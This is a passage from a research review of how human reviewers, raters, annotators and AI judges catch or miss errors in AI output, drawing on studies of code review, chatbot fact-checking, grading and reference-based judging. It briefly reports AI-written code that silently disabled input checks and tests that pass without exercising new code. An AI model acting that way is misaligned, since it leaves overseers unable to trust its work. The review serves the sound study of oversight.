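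After the experiment, Ferman and Finamor realised that they could get another estimate from the second state. People who catch the error only when a result surprises them should, if they saw the expected result first, miss it in the first state and catch it in the second. About 2.0% of those who saw the expected result first did so. In the other group, only people who notice a contradiction between the states should follow that pattern, and 0.5% did. Combining this gap with the first one gives an estimate of 1.4 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.051. A one-sided test, the kind they had planned, gives 0.028. The paper's headline finding, that people are almost 20% more likely to detect errors behind unexpected results, is this 1.4 points as a share of the 7.8% who caught the error in any case.

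The combined estimate depends mostly on the comparison that Ferman and Finamor added later, and therefore on very few people. In groups of roughly 400 applicants, 2.0% and 0.5% are about eight people and two people. The added comparison also assumes that the order of two contradictory results doesn't matter. If people notice a contradiction more readily when the bad result comes second, some of the eight were reacting to the contradiction. Ferman and Finamor reply that this would still show that results influence who looks for bugs. The estimate was 1.7 percentage points in 2024 (p = 0.03) and 0.9 in 2025 (p = 0.47). It was 1.0 (p = 0.12) when they also included applicants who had not shown they could run a regression.

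Skilled coders caught the error more often but were no less affected by the result it produced. Among applicants who saw the expected result first, 9.6% of those with above-median scores on the opening questions caught the error in the first state, compared with 3.9% of the rest. The estimated effect of an unexpected result was 1.4 points for the higher scorers and 0.6 for the lower scorers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that skill makes the problem worse, but they give no reason to think that hiring better coders would solve it.

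The share of people who missed the mistake matters more than the gap for anyone who relies on surprise to expose errors. About 91% of applicants in the unexpected-first group left the 99s in their submitted answer, even though that answer implied that the programme harmed pupils and similar programmes had helped in all six trials. The experiment recorded applicants' answers but not their time, so it doesn't show how hard they checked. Some may have searched hard and found nothing, while others may have assumed that this programme really was harmful. They were also checking their own work while competing for a job, which may differ from routine checking of an AI system's work.

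Ferman and Finamor suggest that the problem could be worse in placebo tests, where researchers apply their method to something the treatment can't have affected. Researchers expect to find no effect and usually want to find none, so a bug that hides an effect looks like a successful test. Automated tests of AI-written code have a similar weakness, because a test that never runs the new code will also pass.

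### Errors planted in a manuscript

The difference in detection was much larger in a trial by Emerson and colleagues, summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). The researchers fabricated two versions of a clinical trial report, one with a positive main finding and one that found no difference. They sent a randomly chosen version to each of 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned a review. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, each version contained five deliberate errors, subtle enough that only a trained reviewer reading carefully would notice them.

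Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version, for detection rates of about 17% and 8%. They recommended the positive version for publication more often (97.3% vs. 80.0%). They also gave its methods section a higher score (8.24 vs. 7.53), although the two methods sections were identical.

The experiment by Emerson and colleagues is stronger evidence of uneven detection than the World Bank experiment, but it is harder to connect to expectations. It varied whether the finding was positive, and a positive finding might be more expected, more welcome or more interesting to a surgeon. Reviewers who intend to reject a paper may also list faults they would otherwise have noticed but left out. Without a count of how often reviewers criticised sound passages, we can't tell whether those who reported more faults were better at distinguishing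 faulty passages from sound ones or just more willing to criticise.

Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment at a psychology conference that also suggests a preference for positive results. Such a preference can change what reviewers recommend without changing how many errors they find, as a 2016 trial covered by HealthDay shows. In the trial, 119 reviewers read a manuscript with the names of prestigious authors and institutions either visible or hidden. When the names were visible, 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when they were hidden, and reviewers rated the methods more highly. But the two groups found similar numbers of errors and took about as long to return their reviews. The names probably made reviewers more generous rather than more careless, though an editor who saw only the recommendations might have concluded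 the opposite.

### Eye tracking and the AI label

Studies of how people review AI-written code have mostly varied a label on the code rather than the result it produces. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages carried a label giving the name of a fictional AI tool, the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, though people had written all of it before ChatGPT existed. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from that of the code's quality.

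An eye tracker records *fixations*, the pauses in which a reader takes something in, and *saccades*, the jumps between them. Participants fixated for longer on code with the AI label. The label added about 5 seconds to the roughly 15 seconds that six lines normally took, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time for a 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short passages. The length of the saccades did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. However, time is also a measure of scrutiny, and by that measure participants did put in more effort.

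The study did not establish whether the extra time helped participants find errors. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score detection, and they told participants that they would not assess performance. Suspicion may not account for all of the extra time, because unlabelled code came without a prompt to compare it with. In interviews afterwards, 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review, and seven of those treated it at least partly as a requirement that they compared with the code.

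The interviews also suggest that a label can change which errors a reviewer looks for. Twenty participants reported applying the same criteria to all the code, and twelve reported changing them. Those who trusted AI tended to expect sound logic but poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency. They might therefore miss a logical error in well-presented code. Those who distrusted AI looked harder for logical errors. One game developer described assuming that a human author probably had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but finding the same complexity odd in an AI system's work.

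Earlier studies also found that labels change where reviewers look. Khojah and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch (a small change to a program) looked less at the code and more at the tests. In 2024, Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that the students who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an AI label can improve the work as well as prolong it, but the students were repairing code rather than deciding whether to accept it.

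Huang and colleagues gave 37 students *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that someone must review before they are added. Labels presented the author as a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes labelled as machine-made slightly less often. According to Alebachew and Brown's *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2024), participants justified this by calling machine-made code too complex and hard to understand, but people had written that code, so the seemingly technical complaint tracked the label rather than the code itself.

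Scrutiny can also change without affecting the verdict. For *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six patches, varying how urgent the patch seemed and how senior its author seemed. Students put more visual effort into patches labelled high-priority and rated their quality higher, but were no more likely to accept them. The author's apparent seniority changed where students looked but not how well they performed. Afterwards, the students did not think either label had influenced their decisions, so asking reviewers how they chose what to check may not reveal much.

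### What a label shows about expectations

A label changes how reliable a reviewer thinks the author is, but asymmetric scrutiny depends on how likely the reviewer thought the answer was. The formula for the chance of error includes both, as the system's accuracy a and the reviewer's prior q. Suppose a label lowers a reviewer's estimate of a from 95% to 80%. For an answer the reviewer thought 90% likely, the chance of error rises from 0.6% to 2.7%. For one the reviewer thought 10% likely, it rises from 32% to 69%. The label is a reason to check both answers more closely, so an experiment that varies only the label can't show whether reviewers treat expected and surprising answers differently. To test that, researchers need to know what reviewers expected, as Ferman and Finamor did from the slider.

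The bias is hard to detect in individual cases, even when reviewers' expectations are recorded. Alebachew and Brown describe experiments by Boonprakong and colleagues, who showed people statements that agreed or disagreed with their opinions while recording eye movements, brain activity and skin conductance. People spent longer on the statements they disagreed with. But when the researchers trained four classifiers to detect bias from these signals, the best was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. A difference that is clear across a group may be too small to show which reviews it affected.

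A label may also have no average effect, either because reviewers ignore it or because it makes some more suspicious and others less so. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with labels randomly presenting the author as junior or very senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when its author was labelled very senior, though they did not comment on it any more or less.

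These engineers were used to AI, and 98% of them used it to generate code. Butler and colleagues point to an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where engineers who had not adopted AI rated AI-assisted authors as less competent, while those who had adopted it rated them almost no lower. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message beside the code. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues counted the engineers' comments, not the bugs they found. Some engineers left no comments even on the code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

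Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment that measured errors, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision and varied the code's apparent author and complexity. An AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Khojah and colleagues found that an AI label added the most reading time on longer and more complex passages. Reviewers may therefore miss the most errors in the same code where an AI label makes them spend the most extra time.

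### How developers choose what to read closely

In surveys, developers mostly say they choose what to check closely by risk and size. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check the work of AI coding agents, systems that can edit files and run programs themselves. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code, 57% paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it about the same way as any other.

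Choosing what to review by risk takes account of the harm an error could do, and choosing by size directs attention to code that is hard to understand. But neither method picks out a small, plausible mistake in an ordinary change, and 51% of the developers had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Reading everything is not realistic for most of them, as 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

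Developers also report holding AI-written changes to a higher standard. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 44% would block the AI-written change, compared with 19% for the human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55% thought it was enough to reason through critical cases themselves, about twice the share for human-written changes. Respondents also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. These answers may overstate what people do, because many of Khojah and colleagues' participants also reported reviewing AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed that they read it for longer without scanning it more closely.

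Evidence from project records is mixed on how much review happens. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have read the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have contained more problems. However, Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review.

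Acceptance records provide even less evidence about checking. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions from an AI coding tool at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they, and others on the same project, had often accepted suggestions before. A model that used these acceptance histories and the coding context predicted decisions with 92% accuracy on a balanced dataset, before developers saw the suggestions. Some developers may accept suggestions out of habit, or the tool may work consistently better for some people and projects. The logs don't show how closely anyone read the code, so they aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

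Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others at work. Only 25% of those surveyed read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Nearly all respondents (99%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. About half of the developers with eight or more years of experience read every line thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less.

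Developers who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported accepting more buggy code (a correlation of 0.66), while those who read code more carefully reported accepting less (−0.53). This fits the idea that errors pass when the output matches what the reviewer expects, but it is weak evidence of causation. The same people reported both their habits and their mistakes, and careful readers may differ in other ways, such as choosing simpler tasks for AI. They may also find more of the bugs they have accepted, which would make the real correlation stronger than the reported one.

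The developers said they mostly checked code by running it. The code that got through typically worked in a quick demonstration but broke in a part the demonstration had not reached. One AI-written fix silently disabled the checks on what users could enter. A developer merged another change after only skimming it, because the AI system had supplied a confident summary of the unusual cases the code was supposed to handle.

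Doubt did not always lead to checking either. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who doubted some code but accepted it because discarding it would have wasted the money spent generating it. The developer planned to fix any bugs later. Another developer stopped an AI agent partway through a task after seeing that its reasoning had gone wrong, but later could not find a small bug in the finished program.

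## How raters and annotators check AI answers

People who rate AI answers can research a wrong answer at length and come away more confident in it. In other studies, raters accept wrong answers because they trust the system or because rejecting an answer takes more work. None of the experiments in this section deliberately varied what people expected the answer to be, so they show more about how errors get past raters than about whether raters miss expected errors more often than surprising ones.

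### What users report and what their conversations show

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about *hallucinations*, the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed hallucinations. More than half of that group recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

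Cues like these help people notice surprising errors, so the hallucinations they remember are probably the ones that looked odd. Another 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered one, including one person who had not noticed any but could not rule it out.

About 11% of respondents also said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, and one relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never for complex questions in unfamiliar areas. Statements about trust don't show how often people check, but Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys on that point. In one, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and in the other, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

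Conversation logs show how users respond to AI answers without relying on their memories. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and used a language model to sort the messages. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked the chatbot to support or confirm its answer, or disputed it, while in the rest the user continued without doing either.

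That figure could understate scrutiny because the logs don't include searches outside the chat, so a user who looked up an answer, found it correct and moved on counts as having accepted it without question. It could also overstate scrutiny, since asking a chatbot whether it is sure relies on the same system that may have made the mistake. The answers often gave users little else to check. Almost a third appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

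The logs don't record what users believed beforehand either. A user who corrects an answer evidently has a different one in mind, but may have held it all along or just found it by searching. A user who carries on may have agreed with the answer or had no opinion. Biswas and Lin's data therefore can't show whether people question surprising answers more than expected ones.

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they make mistakes, and some researchers have tried showing users where the mistakes might be. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw shading on individual words. Participants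 could search the web or open links before deciding.

Shading individual words made participants agree with the model more often. Scoring each step did not, but it led participants to run fewer searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they felt the scores replaced some of the checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The experiment varied the information participants saw about the answer's reliability, but not their prior beliefs.

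*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar loss of effort in an online fact-checking experiment, where people tried less hard when an AI system made a confident prediction. Yet they also gave the system's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overrated their own information. Reduced effort therefore does not always mean that someone trusts the system too much.

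### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people check every answer. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, so most participants could not answer from memory.

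For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and set the slider again. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The researchers told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

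About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one Lojban item, for example, the two translations offered for a sentence about crying at a funeral differed by a single word. According to GPT-4's answer, one word meant "cry" and the other "scream", and its first two questions were about the exact meaning of each.

Participants with the research questions gave the right answer 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* adds ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers and relied only on web research. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied very widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the top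 two scores show that a non-expert could find most of the answers online.

Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, which was reasonable because it was usually right. Researching the answer then made them more confident still, on average, even when GPT-4 was wrong. However, from the first slider setting to the last, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

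Recchia and colleagues' participants opened sources for every question and recorded their screens while they did so, but they had trouble choosing and weighing the evidence. A rule that reviewers must check every output would have changed nothing, because the participants were already doing that. The analyst at the mail-order firm failed in a different way, by never opening the query behind the price answer.

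Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many took finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that GPT-4 must be right. Another worked through the research questions, saw that the results agreed with GPT-4, and accepted its answer. A third couldn't understand the law and chose GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 was right more often than not.

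Finding nothing wrong is some evidence that an answer is right, but how strong depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer, and a search has a 20% chance of finding a clear contradiction if the answer is wrong and no chance if it is right. Finding nothing should then raise the reviewer's confidence to 79%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to zero. Across many wrong answers, confidence after the search would average about 63%, down from 75%. A reviewer can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but if confidence rises on average across wrong answers, the reviewer is probably reading too much into searches that find nothing.

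Confirming one of the answer's supporting claims may be even weaker evidence that the answer is right. A wrong legal answer might quote the rule and list its exceptions correctly but apply the wrong exception. Looking up the rule will confirm that part of the answer whether or not the conclusion is right. GPT-4's research questions often led to checks of this kind. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

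In the second of the study's two waves, the researchers paid participants an extra $15 for each correct answer, but confidence in the wrong answers still rose after research. The research questions slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave (72% vs. 74%) and made no clear difference in the second.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. On their account, participants believed GPT-4's answer once they had read it, then gave too much weight to whatever supported it. The study design does not rule out other explanations. No group set the slider a third time without doing research, so participants' confidence may have risen partly because they spent longer thinking about a system they knew was usually right. GPT-4 may also have made its mistakes on the questions where online sources are most likely to mislead a non-expert.

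The experiment measured participants' priors but did not vary them, and its analyses compare GPT-4's right answers with its wrong ones. The first slider setting could also be used to compare answers that matched a participant's first guess with answers that contradicted it, which would be a closer test of asymmetric scrutiny.

### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. The researchers thought participants did better partly because they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. If so, ordinary people could catch the mistakes of a system that knew more than they did.

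In the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who ended with the right answer to factual multiple-choice questions had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 85%, even though the person hasn't found any mistakes by examining what the model wrote. Their advantage over the model alone comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong. If a later model can correctly answer every question the person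 can, that advantage disappears, and the person has no way to catch the model's remaining errors.

The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. Bowman and colleagues also used questions about long stories, and for these the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants had only five minutes for each story question, too little to read the whole story, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

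To see how people did without that advantage, Recchia and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the same four subjects as their main study. Each of 192 online participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. GPT-3.5's own answers, recorded in advance, were right on three of each participant's questions and wrong on the fourth. Participants scored about 55% before the conversations and 71% after them, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the recorded answers.

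Of the 192 participants, 72 ended with the right answer on the question where the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to the right answer without the participant having to expose a mistake. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, worked out the right answer from the model's various replies, or both. Questioning the model therefore seems to have corrected about one error in five. Recchia and colleagues point out that questioning would work less well on a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

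Half of the participants had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned, but showed no clear advantage overall. Like the main study, this experiment recorded priors without varying them. It varied the arguments people saw and whether they knew about a possible bonus.

### A chatbot that makes the tempting mistake

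In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) planted errors that many people would have made by themselves. Participants answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a question of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

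Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. For each question, the researchers randomly instructed it to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. The table shows how often participants answered correctly in the first and third experiments, including when they chose not to consult the chatbot.

| Experiment | No chatbot available | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
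|---|---|---|---|
| First, in a laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, online, no bonus | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, online, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants in the laboratory consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those with access were also more confident in their answers than those without (77 vs. 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), even though the researchers had made the chatbot answer wrongly about half the time.

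Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They count a case of surrender whenever a participant consults the chatbot and then gives its wrong answer, but this doesn't show how much the participant checked. Someone who worked through the notebook problem, got 20 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. Such cases may be common, because people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong in the first experiment.

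Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right but not how much participants trusted it, and every planted error was the intuitive answer. Their experiments therefore can't separate trust in the chatbot from agreement with the participant's own first thought. Separating them would take a chatbot that sometimes gave a wrong answer nobody finds tempting, such as 35 cents for the pen. If participants accepted the intuitive 20 cents far more often than 35, their first thought would be influencing them, whereas trust would be the better explanation if they accepted both equally often.

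Participants followed the chatbot's right answers, which contradicted intuition, more often than its tempting wrong ones. This is one hint that surprise did not put them off. If they had simply rejected whatever surprised them, they would have followed the wrong answers more often. But the right answers also came with sound explanations, and people who asked the chatbot before thinking about the question may not have expected any particular answer.

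In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without the bonus and feedback, and 8% of its right answers, compared with 12%. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3), not just more suspicious.

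The bonus and feedback did not reduce the harm from the chatbot's errors. Participants who received them scored 19 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with 12 points lower for the other participants. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well participants chose which of the chatbot's answers to follow.

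People can also accept wrong answers when they have no prior belief about the question. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a later experiment that used a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions. Without AI, participants said they didn't know 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying participants for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%. Participants who would otherwise have said "don't know" had no firm answer for the model to match, so it seems more likely that they accepted its answers because they trusted it.

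### Wrong grades from a colleague or a machine

Experienced professionals can fail to correct an error even when they have everything they need to see it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong, either too harsh (four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so it deserved 2).

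A list beside the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade without judging the answers themselves. Each teacher entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be off by 3 points.

When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.58 if they believed an AI system had. These averages differ by about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 22%, using a statistical model that allows for differences between the teachers. The original grade mattered far more than the label, since teachers removed only about half of the error even when they thought a colleague had made it.

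When the grade was too lenient, teachers were off by 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily produce. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result doesn't show that the label made no difference. A direct comparison of the two versions found that the AI label had a different effect on harsh grades than on lenient ones.

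The researchers recorded teachers' verdicts but did not measure how long they looked at the exercise, and the list made the error easy to detect. A teacher might have seen that the work deserved 2 and still given 4 out of kindness, which would count as an error of 2 points. Goulas and colleagues accept that grading in schools is more ambiguous, which could make teachers either rely more on AI advice or be more inclined to judge for themselves.

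Their explanation is that teachers accept a harsh AI grade when they think the system is competent and responsible. The evidence for this is unconvincing. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, whether it graded harshly or leniently. If teachers defer to a grader because they think it is able, they should have deferred less to the AI.

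Teachers' expectations might be another explanation. If teachers expect an AI system to mark strictly, a lenient grade would surprise them more than a harsh one, and they would correct it more readily. But Goulas and colleagues varied the label and the direction of the error without recording what grade teachers expected, so the experiment can't test this.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

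Annotators, who label or verify data, often make a long series of small decisions in which accepting an AI system's suggestion takes one click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the design of such a task affects the errors people catch. They showed 2,784 participants tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with figures an AI system had extracted from them, and asked them to accept each figure or flag it as wrong.

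Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct figure. According to the later version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They had to do the extra work only when they rejected a figure, so an unsure annotator could save effort by accepting it.

This could have happened in two ways. Participants may have noticed that a figure looked wrong but let it pass to avoid typing, which would be a higher threshold for rejection. Or they may have looked less closely at the tables because finding an error only meant more work, which would be less scrutiny. The number of corrections doesn't show which it was. The difference matters to anyone running an annotation project, because a lower rate of corrections could look like an improvement in the AI system when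 only the form had changed.

Beck and colleagues also varied participants' first impression of the system by making its figures in the first three tables either all right or all wrong. Neither this nor a bonus for high accuracy had a meaningful effect on later performance. The early tables were a way to change trust in the system, but the experiment didn't vary what participants expected the figures to be. Someone looking up a company's emissions in a table would seldom have reason to expect one figure over another.

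Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance. Some participants answered questions about AI and automation a week before the task, so their performance on it could not have influenced those answers. Sceptical participants caught more errors, and those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, so their extra flags were not mostly false alarms.

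Shaw and Nave similarly found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Neither study assigned people their attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. Even so, a team of people who like AI might miss more of its errors than a mixed team. If developers train a model on that team's ratings, the missed errors count as good answers.

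The bonus had no effect, and comparing this result with the other experiments suggests that feedback helps more than a bonus does. Paying for correct answers did not stop Recchia and colleagues' participants from growing more confident in wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants did become better at rejecting wrong answers, but they received feedback after every question, which annotators rarely get, as well as a bonus. This evidence is tentative because the tasks were very different.

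## How AI judges treat answers that conflict with what they know

Language models reason longer when a result conflicts with their first guess, but much of the extra reasoning is redundant. Some AI judges reject an answer that matches the answer key because it contradicts what they learned in training, and others accept a wrong answer because it agrees with what they learned.

Priors are easier to measure in a model than in a person. Researchers can ask a model the same question dozens of times, and it has no memory of its earlier attempts.

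### Extra reasoning after a surprising result

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. They found a model's first guess by cutting off its working and making it answer at once, 64 times for each question. They then let it reason normally and compared the quick answers with its final one, using the average distance for numerical questions and the share of quick answers that differed for multiple-choice questions.

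One task was to count how often a letter appears in a word. When counting the r's in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, first guessed two. It then counted three, which is correct, but kept rechecking the answer.

The researchers tested three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and split each set of questions in half by how far the first guess was from the final answer. Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger differences. On letter counting, for example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 736 tokens in that half and 557 in the other.

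Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long reasoning. However, the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether or not it was close to the guess. The difference came afterwards, when they went back over that answer.

Dang and colleagues then ran two experiments on the smallest model to test whether the first guess caused the extra reasoning. In one, they deleted the question from the input as soon as the model reached an answer. This cut the later reasoning by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, although the largest rise was only from 11 to 14 correct answers out of 30. Much of the reasoning that this removed was therefore redundant.

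Deleting the question also removes information the model needs to check its work, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't show that the first guess was responsible. Better evidence is that the deletion reduced the difference between the two halves. Before the deletion, reasoning on the mathematics problems was 43% longer when the guess was far from the final answer. Afterward, it was only 12.5% longer.

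In the other experiment, the researchers changed the model's first guess by training it on statements about letter counts. They compared training on statements about the test words with training on statements about other words. False statements about the test words made the reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. True statements made it 31% shorter and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. A wrong first guess therefore led to more reasoning, but this did not fully make up for the error.

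These models were solving problems rather than judging someone else's answers. If judges behave similarly, they will recheck a surprising answer several times, sometimes without benefit, and stop early when a wrong answer matches their own wrong first guess.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found signs of early stopping in small models. It measured a model's prior by the probability the model gave each option before reasoning. In the main analysis, of one model answering commonsense questions, the model with a firmer prior tended to reason more briefly, give fewer reasons against the other options and conclude with its first choice more often. These are correlations, and a model may be confident because a question is easy and needs little reasoning. But when the model was confidently wrong, reasoning also tended to leave its answer unchanged.

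### Grading against an answer key the judge disagrees with

Many AI judges receive a *reference answer* and decide whether another system's answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones to see whether judges would still follow the reference. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the correct answer, the tiger Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an American actor. Pairing each of the two references with each of the two answers gives four combinations.

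| Reference answer | Answer to grade | Verdict the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

In the last two rows, following the reference means going against what the judge learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when randomly chosen false ones replaced them. The accuracy of GPT-5, from 2025, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

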